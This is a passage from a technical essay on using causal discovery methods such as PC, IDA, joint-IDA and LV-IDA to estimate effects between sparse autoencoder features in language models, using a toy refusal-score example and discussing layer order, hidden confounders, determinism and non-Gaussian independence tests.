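Researchers often change several features together, as Joad and colleagues did when they steered with the average direction of ten features. Nandy and colleagues extended IDA to this case with *joint-IDA*. The effect of X₁ in a joint intervention on X₁ and X₂ is the change in Y per unit of X₁ while X₂ stays at its imposed value, so it includes only the directed paths from X₁ to Y that avoid X₂. In Nandy and colleagues' six-variable example, X₁ has an effect of 1.49 by itself and 0.99 in a joint intervention with X₂. No regression of Y on X₁ gives 0.99, whichever of the other four variables, if any, it adjusts for.

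One of their two methods computes joint effects from single ones. With two interventions and X₁ before X₂, the paths to remove are those that go through X₂, so

joint effect of X₁ on Y = (effect of X₁ on Y) − (effect of X₁ on X₂) × (effect of X₂ on Y)

which in their example is 1.49 − 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.99. For A and B in the refusal example, the effect of A becomes 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0 if A causes B. If B causes A, the effect of A was zero to begin with. Both graphs therefore agree that A does nothing once B is fixed, although they disagree about A alone.

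Joint interventions also complicate the list of parent sets. A may have no parents or the parent B, and B may have no parents or the parent A, which makes four combinations. Two are impossible, because the edge between A and B would be missing if neither were a parent of the other, and they would form a cycle if each were a parent of the other. Joint-IDA therefore has to look beyond a single feature's neighbourhood and check that the parent sets can occur in the same DAG.

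### Later refinements

The minimum absolute value is a poor way to rank features like A, because it is zero whenever some DAG in the class has no directed path from X to Y, and all such features tie for last place. *A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (2021) first sorts pairs of variables into definite causes, possible causes and definite non-causes, then ranks the last two groups by their largest possible effect. The method improved on IDA's predictions for five simulated networks of 100 genes each.

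Another refinement deals with unstable rankings. As Asvatourian, Coutzac and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating causal effects of time-dependent exposures on a binary endpoint*, *causal stability ranking* runs IDA on 100 random subsamples and records how often each of the p covariates lands among the top q. For a covariate that does so in a share Π of the runs, the false positive rate per covariate is at most

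q² / [p²(2Π − 1)]

With 5,000 features, a top-50 cutoff and Π = 0.75, this is 0.0002, or about one false positive among all the features. Subsampling can reveal rankings that depend on chance, but not errors that recur in every subsample, such as those due to a missing common cause.

Asvatourian and colleagues adapt IDA to repeated measurements on melanoma patients and a yes-or-no outcome, ruling out effects of later measurements on earlier ones. Nandy and colleagues and *Estimating causal effects with a non-paranormal method* relax the Gaussian assumption to cover variables that become jointly Gaussian after each is transformed by its own increasing function. No such function can make an SAE feature Gaussian, because it maps all the feature's zeros to the same value.

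### When the graph is wrong

IDA's range reflects uncertainty about which graph in the class is the true one, not sampling error in the regressions or in the estimated class. The regressions have standard errors, but Maathuis and Nandy point out that these are calculated as if the estimated CPDAG were correct, so they understate the uncertainty.

The problem is severe in the 50-token version of the refusal example, where PC often gives the edge between B and Y two opposite directions. If the software writes B → Y last, IDA estimates the effect of B as about 0.5. If it writes Y → B last, Y is a parent of B, and IDA reports an effect of exactly zero. Either way, IDA lists only one possible effect for B, so a reader can't see the problem from the output. The original paper reports a milder case from a simulation with 1,000 observations. The true class allowed only one effect, about 0.63, but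 in some of the 50 data sets a wrong graph added zero to the list.

When a confidence interval for an effect is computed from the same data used to choose the graph, the chance fluctuations that favoured that graph also distort the estimate. Splitting the sample avoids this problem, but Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, note that if the first half of the data selects a wrong graph, the second half yields a valid interval for the wrong quantity. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (2022) corrects for using the data twice but has the same limitation, because its target is the effect as the learned graph defines it.

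Chang and colleagues instead target the true effect. They run PC many times with a lower cut-off for keeping an edge, each time replacing every test statistic with a random draw from a normal distribution centred on its observed value. With enough runs, at least one run's draws should be close enough to the true values for PC to recover the right graph. They discard outputs that are not valid CPDAGs, compute an interval for every DAG represented by the remaining CPDAGs, and report the union of these intervals. In the limit of large samples, the union contains the true effect with at least the chosen probability, but it can be very wide.

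Some of that width is unavoidable. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, studies linear Gaussian models with an edge too weak to detect reliably, and asks how long an interval must be to be honest, meaning valid for every model under consideration. The answer depends on the edge's role in the graph. Suppose Z may be either a common cause of X and Y or a step between them. If the edge between X and Z is weak, the two graphs give nearly the same effect of X on Y, so choosing the wrong one adds little error. Zhao calls such an edge *benign*. Now suppose the edge between X and Z is strong, and its direction can be inferred only from a weak arrow W → X. Without that arrow the two graphs are equivalent, but their effects still differ by a fixed amount. Zhao calls the weak arrow *malignant*, and an honest interval near it doesn't shrink as the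 sample grows.

The edge C → B in the previous section's variant of the refusal example is of this kind. Adding it let PC orient A → B, which settles the effect of A at 0.4. If C → B is too weak to detect, the possible effects are again 0.4 and 0. A valid interval has to cover both values and everything between them, but a valid set can leave out the values in between. Zhao proves that the union of the intervals for all candidate graphs is valid, and that its total length is at most a constant multiple of what someone who knew the graph would need. For A, the union would be two short intervals, one near 0 and one near 0.4. This is essentially IDA's output with error bars, except that the candidates include every way of orienting a set of edges known to contain all the true ones.

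Recording more text does not remove this difficulty from SAE data, even at millions of tokens, because the cut-off that keeps the number of tests manageable still deletes weak edges, some of which may be malignant.

### The yeast experiments

The main evidence that IDA can predict real interventions comes from gene deletions in yeast. In *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (2010), Maathuis, Colombo, Kalisch and Bühlmann applied IDA to 63 samples of unmodified yeast, with the activity of about 5,360 genes in each, and ranked the predicted effects of each gene on the others. They compared the predictions with about 1.2 million effects measured in separate experiments, which had deleted more than 230 of the genes one at a time and were not used to make the predictions. The aim was to identify the largest measured effects. Over the first few thousand predictions,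 IDA found more of these than random guessing did, and more than the lasso and the elastic net, two forms of regression designed for many covariates.

Later work weakened this result considerably. Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, write that it depends "in a rather sensitive way" on what counts as a correct prediction. Bühlmann co-wrote both the original paper and this one. The 2016 paper proposes a much stricter criterion, under which a deletion has a strong effect only if it pushes both the deleted gene and the affected gene outside the range of all their other measurements.

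The number of effects found depends heavily on the criterion. In a larger yeast data set, with 160 unmodified samples and 1,479 deletions, about 0.1% of gene pairs meet the strict criterion. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) used the same data but counted an effect whenever the affected gene fell in the top or bottom 1% of its usual range. By that criterion, 9.2% of pairs count, nearly eighty times as many. About 2% of pairs would pass by chance even if no deletion affected any other gene.

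The 2015 paper also tested IDA, using the looser criterion. Two of IDA's eight highest-ranked predictions were correct. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six, so the test provides no evidence that IDA was useful. Ranking pairs by correlation got one right, and the paper's own method got six. That method searches for sets of variables that predict the outcome equally well in unmodified and modified yeast, so it needs data from interventions, but not from the one whose effect it predicts.

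Eight predictions are too few to show that IDA failed. The researchers had also used a purely predictive method to narrow the candidate causes of each gene to ten, which may have removed common causes that IDA needed. But the larger data set should have suited IDA better than the original 63 samples, and IDA did not repeat its earlier success. At best, the yeast experiments show that IDA can sometimes improve on regression for choosing which experiments to run first. They do not show that its lower bounds hold for individual genes, because both studies scored rankings.

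*Joint estimation of causal effects from observational and intervention gene expression data* (2013) simulated ten genes and compared IDA, which used only observational data, with a method that used only one deletion experiment per gene. IDA estimated the effects slightly better when the measurements were very noisy. A third method, which combined both kinds of data, did better than IDA, especially when the noise was low.

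### From genes to features

The case for observation is weaker in a language model, where an ablation has no measurement noise. Running the same text with and without a feature gives the exact change in Y for every token, and the researcher can repeat this on as much text as needed. A deletion experiment in yeast takes laboratory work and yields one noisy sample. Choosing the most promising experiments therefore saves a biologist much more work than it saves someone who can ablate thousands of features in an afternoon.

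Genes also fit the assumptions better than SAE features do. The *Bacillus* data covered nearly the whole genome, which made it plausible that few common causes were missing, and the logarithm of a gene's activity is roughly Gaussian. SAE features leave out the SAE's reconstruction error, and they are far from Gaussian because they are zero on most tokens. But a researcher can record millions of tokens, so the regressions would be far more precise than any in yeast.

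Parent adjustment doesn't require Gaussian features, but reducing an effect to one number requires linearity. If the relationships are nonlinear, a feature's effect depends on the value an intervention gives it. Che and Li's unfamiliar-name feature, for example, had a far larger effect beyond its natural range than within it. A single slope per feature might therefore describe small changes well and still be badly wrong about large ones.

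Giving all covariates equal variance also understates the effects of sparse features. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, always with an activation of 10. Its standard deviation is then about 0.1, so a standardized effect describes a change a hundred times smaller than the change from ablating the feature when it fires. Ranking features by standardized effect would put rare ones at the bottom even if they completely control the model's behaviour on the tokens where they fire. The original units are better for predicting ablations. If θ is the total effect per unit, a linear model predicts that ablating the feature changes Y by −θz on a token where its activation is z. One extra run of the model is enough to check this prediction.

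## What a transformer's structure does to the assumptions

PC and IDA start from a table of numbers and use no information about where it came from. A language model's activations come from a program with a known structure, which settles the direction of most edges in advance. But the way the program works also undermines the assumptions of causal sufficiency and faithfulness, and recording activations on more text does not fix this.

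### Layer order

A transformer computes its layers in order, so within one forward pass a feature in layer 9 cannot affect a feature in layer 5. Information also flows only from left to right in the text. When the model writes text, however, a layer-9 feature can change the next token, which then enters the first layer and can affect layer-5 features at later positions. Treating a feature at each token position as a separate variable preserves the order.

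If we know the order of all the variables, each edge in the skeleton must point from the earlier variable to the later one, so only one DAG in the class remains. For ten features that are all adjacent to one another, the order reduces 3,628,800 possible graphs to one. We still have to assume sufficiency and faithfulness, because without them the skeleton may be wrong.

In the refusal example, PC could not orient the edge between the chemical-names feature A and the danger feature B, so IDA gave A the possible effects {0.4, 0}. If A is in layer 5 and B in layer 9, the edge must be A → B, and the set shrinks to {0.4}. If the layers are reversed, the set shrinks to {0}.

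Layers order groups of features but not the features within a group. Epidemiologists have the same kind of knowledge when they measure people in successive waves. Bang and Didelez (2023), in *Do we become wiser with time?*, call these groups *tiers*. The tiers orient every edge between tiers, and R1, the rule against new v-structures, can then orient some edges within a tier. In their example with seven edges and three tiers, the CPDAG orients two edges, the tiers orient two more, and R1 orients another two, which leaves one edge undirected.

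In simulations, Bang and Didelez found that detailed knowledge of the order of early variables orients more edges than equally detailed knowledge of the order of late ones. Sparse graphs gain most because R1 needs pairs that are not adjacent. R1 can't orient edges within a cluster where every pair is adjacent, so with ten mutually adjacent features, five in each of two layers, knowing the layer order still leaves 5! × 5! = 14,400 possible graphs.

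IDA can use tiers without modification. With other kinds of outside knowledge, a parent set for X may seem valid when only X's neighbourhood is checked but force a cycle elsewhere in the graph, so IDA's local version can accept parent sets that occur in no DAG. Bang and Didelez proved that tiers never cause this problem.

Knowing the order also makes some failures of faithfulness harmless. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) analyses three variables in which X₁ causes X₂ and both cause X₃, with noise of variance 1. Holding X₃ fixed creates a dependence between its two causes. If X₁ affects X₂ with coefficient 0.25 and both affect X₃ with coefficient 0.5, this new dependence cancels the real one, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. PC then finds X₁ and X₂ independent given X₃ and removes a true edge. If we know that X₃ comes last, we can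 avoid this error by testing for an edge from X₁ to X₂ without holding X₃ fixed.

Someone who knows that X₃ comes last has no reason to run that test. Bang and Didelez (2025) show in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* that if any set separates two variables, some separating set contains nothing from a later tier than theirs. The algorithm from Franquesa Monés and colleagues gets part of this benefit without being given an order. It identifies some downstream variables and leaves them out of later conditioning sets. In one four-variable example, this avoids the only test that would have caused an error.

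With a complete order, PC needs only one test per pair of variables, and Uhler and colleagues point out that faithfulness problems then do not arise. CircuitLasso also relies on the layer order, regressing later features on earlier ones.

### Features from the same layer

Two features that an SAE computes from the same activation vector h have no order, and neither causes the other, because the encoder calculates each feature zⱼ directly from h. Editing h and encoding it again may change several features at once, but only because each depends on h. Any correlation between two such features comes from their shared inputs, the tokens and earlier activations that produced h.

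Suppose A and B come from the same vector. Their correlation of 0.8 is then due to their shared inputs, and neither A → B nor A ← B describes what the network does. A cannot affect refusal through B, so its effect is 0. IDA's other value, 0.4, is calculated from the graph with A → B, which the architecture rules out.

We therefore have to distinguish two graphs. In a graph of the network's computation, an arrow means that changing one activation during a run changes another. In a graph of the text, the variables are properties of documents, and an arrow from chemistry to danger means that if more people wrote about chemistry, dangerous requests would become more common. Changing what people write is a different intervention from changing an activation, since removing the chemistry feature from h does not alter what the user asked. We can infer little about the effects of changing an activation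 from the effects of changing what people write.

A CPDAG over features from one layer and one position could describe only the text graph. It could do even that only if each feature accurately detected its topic and the data included every common cause of the topics. The writer's purpose is an obvious common cause, but there may be no feature that captures it.

Edges between layers can mix the two graphs. In GPT-2 small, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* reports an edge between a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 and a feature in layer 12 for words ending in "-self". The paper calls the correlation spurious and suggests that the two ideas tend to occur in the same sentences. Layer order would still point this edge from layer 11 to layer 12, so a directed edge between layers is not by itself evidence that the network uses one feature to compute the other.

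One advantage of same-layer features is that none of them works through another, so regressing Y on all of them at once cannot hide one feature's effect by holding another fixed. If the features captured everything that the later layers receive, and the model were linear, this regression would give each feature's total effect, but in practice they leave out much of what those layers receive.

### Hidden common causes

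Three omissions are almost unavoidable. The first is the SAE's error term ε, which stays in the residual stream, so the error from layer 5 can affect both a feature in layer 9 and the output. The second is any concept the dictionary has no feature for, or whose feature the researcher dropped to make PC feasible. The third is information that attention brings in from other tokens. For example, a table of features at the last token leaves out the features at an earlier instruction, which may influence dozens of those in the table. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* accepts that sufficiency holds only approximately, citing the SAE error and the residual stream, which carries the output of every earlier layer past the components in the graph.

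The standard algorithm for data with hidden variables is FCI (Fast Causal Inference). It searches for *maximal ancestral graphs* (MAGs), which represent the recorded variables without drawing the hidden ones. Malinsky and Spirtes (2016), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Ancestral Graph Markov Models*, explain how to read the edges. X → Y means that X causes Y, directly or through other variables, though the two may also share a hidden cause. X ↔ Y means that neither causes the other, so their dependence comes from something hidden.

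Like PC, FCI begins by removing edges and finding v-structures, although it sometimes has to search for separating sets beyond a variable's neighbours. It then applies more orientation rules than PC does. The result is a *partial ancestral graph* (PAG), which represents all the MAGs that imply the same conditional independences. A circle at the end of an edge means that some of these MAGs have an arrowhead there and others do not.

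With the test results from the refusal example, FCI returns

A ∘–∘ B ∘→ Y ←∘ C

From the same tests, PC infers that the danger feature B and the refusal-rule feature C cause refusal. FCI infers only that refusal causes neither, which we already knew because refusal is the model's output.

Adding the layer order lets us rule out a hidden common cause of B and Y. If A comes before B, then B does not cause A, and the edge between them has an arrowhead at B. If a hidden variable U affected both B and Y, B would be a collider on the path A → B ← U → Y, and holding B fixed would make A and Y dependent. But PC's tests found A and Y independent given B, so there is no such U. B must therefore be a cause of Y, and the regression coefficient of 0.5 is its effect. Malinsky and Spirtes call an edge like B → Y *visible*. The argument also works if A and B come from the same vector, since the edge between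 them is then A ↔ B. The data contain no variable that relates to the refusal-rule feature C as A does to B, so a hidden cause could explain any share of C's correlation with refusal.

Malinsky and Spirtes extended IDA to PAGs in an algorithm called LV-IDA, for "latent variables". For each MAG in the class, it records an effect of zero if X is not a cause of Y. Otherwise, it looks for a set of variables whose adjustment removes all confounding. If there is one, LV-IDA records the regression coefficient of X, and if not, it records "NA". Applying this procedure to the example gives the last two rows below:

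| What we assume | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order, no hidden causes | 0.4 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A before B, no hidden causes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A before B, hidden causes possible | 0 or NA | 0.5 | 0 or NA |
| A and B from one vector, hidden causes possible | 0 | 0.5 | 0 or NA |

Layer order therefore establishes the effect of 0.4 for A only if sufficiency holds. Otherwise, SAE error from an earlier layer could account for some or all of the correlation between A and B. The effect of B can still be inferred without sufficiency, but only because one test found an exact independence between A and Y, and real features may seldom show one.

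Ignoring hidden causes can make IDA's bounds wrong even with unlimited data. Malinsky and Spirtes constructed a linear model with eight recorded variables and four hidden ones, and gave IDA and LV-IDA its exact covariances. One variable had a true effect of 0.894 on another. IDA listed 1.345 and 1.481, so its lower bound was well above the true effect. LV-IDA listed NA, 0.894, 1.345 and 1.707. This list includes the true effect, but the NA means that the other values cannot serve as bounds.

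They also simulated 100 sparse graphs of 15 variables, four or five of them hidden, with 1,000 samples each. About 13% of LV-IDA's lists included an NA. On the rest, its mean squared error was 0.022, against 0.056 for IDA, using the best value from each list. This comparison favours LV-IDA because it excludes LV-IDA's unidentifiable cases. The effects LV-IDA reported as large were more often truly large than those IDA reported as large, but LV-IDA also missed more of the large effects.

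LV-IDA is too slow for an SAE layer. The basic version becomes impractical at 15 to 20 variables, and the local version ran on graphs of just over 100. Malinsky and Spirtes doubt that it can handle thousands, though they note that it remains valid on a small part of a larger graph. It remains valid because it allows hidden variables, and the variables left out are treated as hidden. A researcher could therefore apply it to a few dozen features around the refusal score, but would get more NAs.

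Tiers help FCI less reliably than they help PC. Bang and Didelez proved that FCI with tiers draws no wrong conclusions from correct test results, but it may miss valid conclusions that follow from combining the test results with the tier order. Other researchers have proved that it misses none, but only for cases where no hidden variable affects two different tiers. Bang and Didelez describe this assumption as often implausible, and an SAE error that persists through the residual stream violates it.

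### Deterministic activations

Running a model twice on the same prompt gives the same activations, so the noise terms in a structural causal model of its features represent whatever else varies from prompt to prompt, not randomness inside the network. Since the same prompt determines every noise term, there is little reason to expect the terms to be independent.

A transformer's structure puts sufficiency and faithfulness in conflict. Suppose a researcher guards against hidden causes by recording the full layer-5 vectors at every token. These vectors determine everything in the later layers, so once they are fixed, a feature in layer 9 and a feature in layer 12 cannot vary. The two features are then trivially independent, even if one causes the other. If the researcher records less, the features can vary again, but anything left unrecorded may be a common cause.

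The simplest deterministic relation is a copy. Suppose X₂ always equals X₁, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with Y. The PC algorithm tests whether X₁ and Y are independent given X₂. With X₂ fixed, X₁ is constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so PC removes the edge between X₁ and Y. The edge between X₁ and X₂ remains, so PC also tests X₂ and Y given X₁, and removes the edge between them for the same reason. The resulting graph has no edge between Y and either variable, although both predict Y.

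Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) found this in US census data (*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*). Their five variables included annual income and the same income multiplied by a constant to adjust for the survey's timing. PC connected the two income variables to each other and to nothing else, not even occupation or age.

IDA's output then depends on the version. The local version finds the correct slope when it regresses Y on X₁ alone, but when it treats X₂ as a parent of X₁, it regresses Y on both, and that regression has no unique solution. The variant that first looks for a directed path to Y finds none and reports an effect of exactly zero for both X₁ and X₂.

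Near-copies cause almost the same trouble. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ with a correlation of 0.99, and X₂ causes Y with a correlation of 0.5. X₁ and Y are independent given X₂, so PC is right to remove that edge. But the partial correlation of X₂ and Y given X₁ is

(0.5 − 0.99 × 0.495) / √[(1 − 0.99²)(1 − 0.495²)] ≈ 0.08

A cut-off of 0.1, which might be necessary to keep the number of tests manageable, would remove the true edge as well.

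Transformers routinely produce near-copies of features, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* traced the "-self" concept in GPT-2 small through a separate feature in each of layers 8 to 12. PC might well disconnect all five features from an output that depends on the concept. Knowing the layer order can't prevent this, because it only helps orient edges that PC has kept.

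Near-copies can also occur within a layer. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) studies variables that are themselves vectors, such as temperatures on a map. According to the paper, near-deterministic relations are likely between components that are almost indistinguishable, such as neighbouring points on the map, but faithfulness may still hold between whole vectors. This suggests merging near-copies into one variable before running PC. The merged graph could show that the "-self" concept affects the output, but not at which layer the model uses it.

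Some deterministic relations fit no causal graph exactly. *Factored space models* (2024) gives the example of a vector, its mean, and a third variable Z that equals the mean plus noise. Z is independent of the vector given the mean, and independent of the mean given the vector. But Z depends on the two together, so no DAG has d-separations that match all the independences. The same problem can arise in a table that contains both raw activations and SAE features, because an SAE feature is also a summary of a vector.

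*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews earlier attempts to handle determinism. Some methods remove variables that are determined by other variables, while others add tests to the PC algorithm to detect such variables. These methods recover only an equivalence class and do not allow for hidden common causes.

Li and colleagues propose a three-stage method called DGES. It first finds the smallest groups of variables in which one variable is a function of the others. It then builds a graph by adding and removing edges to improve a score, ignoring any independence that arises only because the conditioning set determines one of the variables. Finally, it searches exhaustively for the best-scoring graph over the deterministic groups and their neighbours. On the census data, DGES connected the income variables to sex, age and occupation.

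However, the guarantee for DGES does not cover copies. It requires each variable outside a deterministic group to have fewer direct causes in the group than the group's size minus one. For a pair of copies, that means fewer than one, so the guarantee holds only if neither copy directly affects anything outside the pair. No observational method could do much better, because X₁ → Y and X₂ → Y predict identical data. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) points out that, in general, only an intervention can identify a variable that its parents fully determine. In a language model, that could mean ablating the "-self" feature in layer 12 while leaving layer 11 alone.

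### How often faithfulness nearly fails

Features that are not copies can still violate faithfulness through weak effects and near-cancellations. Uhler and colleagues drew the coefficients of linear Gaussian models each uniformly between −1 and 1 and measured how often at least one partial correlation that should be nonzero had an absolute value of at most λ. If λ is the smallest correlation that PC's tests can detect, PC cannot reliably tell such a correlation from zero.

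For a tree with p variables, the share of models with such a correlation is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1)

With λ = 0.01, this is 9% for ten variables and 63% for a hundred. Detecting correlations that small at α = 0.01 takes roughly 66,000 independent observations. In a tree, the failures come from weak edges, because only one path connects any two variables, so effects along different paths can't cancel. If the skeleton of the ten variables is a ring, the bound counting only the correlations that matter to PC rises to 25%. If one variable affects another through eight intermediate variables in parallel, that bound exceeds 99.99%.

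The last graph is probably the closest to a transformer, where an early feature can reach the output through many later features. These percentages do not apply to a trained network, because its coefficients are not uniform random draws. But the percentages increase because more parallel paths create more combinations of effects that can nearly cancel, and this is also true in a trained network.

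*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves that exact failures of faithfulness are atypical, even when the distribution isn't restricted to a particular family. This offers little reassurance about transformers, which produce deterministic relations by design, or about inference from a finite sample.

PC can be made more cautious by having it rely on a weaker form of faithfulness. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026), which also found near-violations of faithfulness to be very common in simulations, tested such a variant. On models built to be unfaithful, it made almost no false discoveries, while ordinary PC made errors. But the variant often marked many unshielded triples as ambiguous, which would give IDA longer lists of possible effects.

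### Tokens from the same document

The tests also assume that the rows of the table are independent, but neighbouring tokens share a topic, a language and an author, and affect one another through attention. Bang and Didelez make the same point about time series, which follow one unit over time instead of sampling many. Models of time series therefore add assumptions, for example that the causal structure stays the same or changes slowly.

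Treating tokens as independent makes the tests far too confident. Take 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and two unrelated features whose values at any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.3. The million tokens then carry as much information about the correlation between the features as

1,000,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 11,000

independent ones. At α = 0.01, the test should keep an edge only if the correlation exceeds about 0.025. A test that counts a million observations uses a threshold of 0.0026, and would keep an edge between nearly 80% of such unrelated pairs. For features that stay constant throughout a document, such as its language, the effective sample is just 1,000.

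This problem is much easier to fix than the others, because text is plentiful. A researcher can take one token from each document, or keep all the tokens and estimate the error by resampling whole documents. Averaging each feature over a prompt, as CircuitLasso does, also gives one row per prompt, but it discards the token positions and therefore the order in which information moved through the text.

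## Independence tests on sparse, heavy-tailed activations

The Fisher test in PC assumes Gaussian data, and so do the consistency theorems for PC and IDA. SAE features are far from Gaussian, and the raw activations they are computed from often are too. Some parts of PC and IDA remain fully valid without Gaussian data, but others fail even with unlimited text.

### How activations are distributed

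An SAE feature's activation is never negative and is zero on most tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes an SAE that allows exactly 32 of its 4,096 features (0.8%) to fire on each token. Firing rates vary widely between features, with a long tail. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, so even a dense feature can be zero almost 90% of the time. Firing rates are better documented than the distribution of nonzero values. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial data for testing SAEs, defaults to power-law firing rates and draws activation strengths from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, but these are modelling choices.

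Sparsity alone gives a feature's activations high kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a standardized variable. Every normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens, always with the same strength, has a kurtosis of 98. If its strength when it fires instead follows the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, the kurtosis is about 300.

Raw activations are rarely exactly zero, but a few can be enormous. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a handful of coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a single token position, and barely change from one input to the next. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Smaller outliers are also common. *Less is MoE* (2026) reports that in the feed-forward layers of Qwen1.5-MoE, a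 unit at the 99th percentile has about seven times the average magnitude of the median unit.

Massive activations can dominate a correlation. Suppose two coordinates both equal 1,000 on one token in every 1,000, and on all other tokens they are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation over all tokens is 0.999.

Massive activations also affect which features an SAE learns. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that up to 99.9% of the variance can lie along one direction, and that each training run reconstructs this direction from different features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. We would learn little about the model from a causal graph over those 47. Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training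 the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, so it seems worth doing before running any independence test.

### Linear and nonlinear mechanisms

Suppose every variable is a linear function of its parents plus independent noise with finite variance. The correlations then depend only on the coefficients and noise variances, so a Gaussian model with the same coefficients and variances has the same partial correlations. If a set d-separates two variables, their partial correlation given that set is zero, whatever the shape of the noise. The converse requires *linear faithfulness*, the assumption that partial correlations are zero only when the graph implies it. PC can then still find the right equivalence class, and IDA's regressions still target the right effects. Non-Gaussian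 noise can even help, because it carries information about edge direction that correlations don't capture.

Sparse features can hardly be linear functions of one another. If B = bA + noise, with the noise independent of A, then B can be zero on a token where A fires only if the noise exactly cancels bA. This has probability zero when the strength of A varies continuously, so B would have to fire on every token where A does. B is also zero on most tokens and never negative, so b would have to be positive, which means no feature could suppress another. Real features presumably violate both constraints routinely. A linear model is more plausible for the refusal score Y, which varies continuously.

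With nonlinear mechanisms, zero partial correlation and conditional independence do not imply each other. *A Scalable Conditional Independence Test for Nonlinear, Non-Gaussian Data* (Ramsey, 2014) gives the example y = x² + e, with x uniform between −2 and 2 and e uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation is zero even though x largely determines y, so PC would remove a true edge. If two variables each equal Z² plus their own noise of this kind, with Z distributed like x, they are independent given Z. But a linear regression on Z explains none of their variation, and their partial correlation given Z is 0.94. PC would keep a false edge between them, and recording more text would make both errors more certain.

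### When correlation tests reject too often

The Fisher test depends on how much the estimated partial correlation r varies from sample to sample when the true value is zero. If two variables are fully independent and have finite variance, √n · r is approximately standard normal in large samples, whatever their distributions. The test then rejects at a rate close to α, even for non-Gaussian data.

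Two variables can also be uncorrelated without being independent. In that case, as *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) explains, √n · r has a standard deviation of τ instead of 1. For variables with mean zero,

τ² = E[X²Y²] / (E[X²] E[Y²])

This equals 1 under independence and exceeds 1 when large values of X and Y tend to fall on the same tokens.

PC can run into this problem when the conditional independence it is testing is true. Suppose 1% of tokens come from French text, and let Z mark those tokens. Suppose also that two features fire only in French and are independent given Z. Regressing each feature on Z leaves residuals that are zero outside French, so τ² = 0.01/0.01² = 100 and the test statistic has a standard deviation of 10. At α = 0.01, the test rejects independence in about 80% of samples, however much text we record.

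Günther, Ninad and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Independence Testing with Heteroskedastic Data and Applications to Causal Discovery*, analyse the general case, in which the size of the noise depends on another variable. If the noise in both tested variables depends on the same variable, the partial correlation test uses the wrong null distribution. If only one tested variable has such noise, the false positive rate stays correct, though the test may lose power. The regression slopes are unbiased in both cases, so IDA's estimates are less affected than PC's tests. *Randomization Inference* (2024) shows that the false positive rate can approach 1 for variables that are uncorrelated but dependent.

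The usual remedy is to *studentize* the statistic, which means estimating τ from the data and dividing by it. Ramsey does this within the Fisher test, and the correction requires finite fourth moments. In the French example, studentizing would divide the statistic by about 10 and restore the intended error rate.

However, studentizing can raise the false positive rate when features are rare. Two independent features that each fire on 1% of 100,000 tokens fire together on about 10 tokens, usually between 4 and 17. Nearly all the evidence about whether they are related comes from those few tokens. At α = 0.01, the ordinary test still rejects independence in roughly 1% of samples, but the studentized test rejects it in about 3%.

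If two independent features each fire on only 0.1% of tokens, the expected number of joint firings in a sample is 0.1. At least one joint firing occurs in 9.5% of samples, and a single one gives the ordinary test a statistic of 2.8, which is enough to reject independence. The studentized test does far worse, rejecting about 90% of the time. When the features never fire together, the sample lacks the only tokens that could produce a large product, so the estimate of τ is about 0.04 instead of 1. Dividing by that estimate turns a statistic of −0.3, which is too small to reject, into −7.

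A permutation test avoids this error. It shuffles one column many times, recalculates the studentized statistic for each shuffled table, and compares the original value with the shuffled ones. Most of the shuffled tables have no joint firings either, so −7 is no longer unusual. *Randomization Inference* shows that such a test is exact for independent variables and has the right error rate in large samples for variables that are uncorrelated but dependent. The test requires rows that are independent of one another, such as one token per document. PC's conditional tests can't be fixed as simply, because shuffling a column also destroys its relationship with the conditioning variables.

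### Infinite variance

If a variable has infinite variance, its population correlation with any other variable is undefined. A sample correlation can still be computed, but a few of the largest observations can determine it, and it may not converge as the sample grows. The theory behind partial correlation tests and IDA's regressions then does not apply.

A language model with a maximum text length has finitely many possible inputs, so its activations are bounded and all their moments are finite. But the bound doesn't determine how many tokens a test needs. Estimating τ involves fourth-order products, and one extreme token can outweigh a million ordinary ones. This is easy to check by calculating what share of the sum of squared products comes from its few largest terms. If a handful of documents supply most of that sum, the normal approximation is unreliable. Massive activations are the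 clearest case. They occur at a single position, so leaving that position out of the table should remove most of them.

### Ranks instead of values

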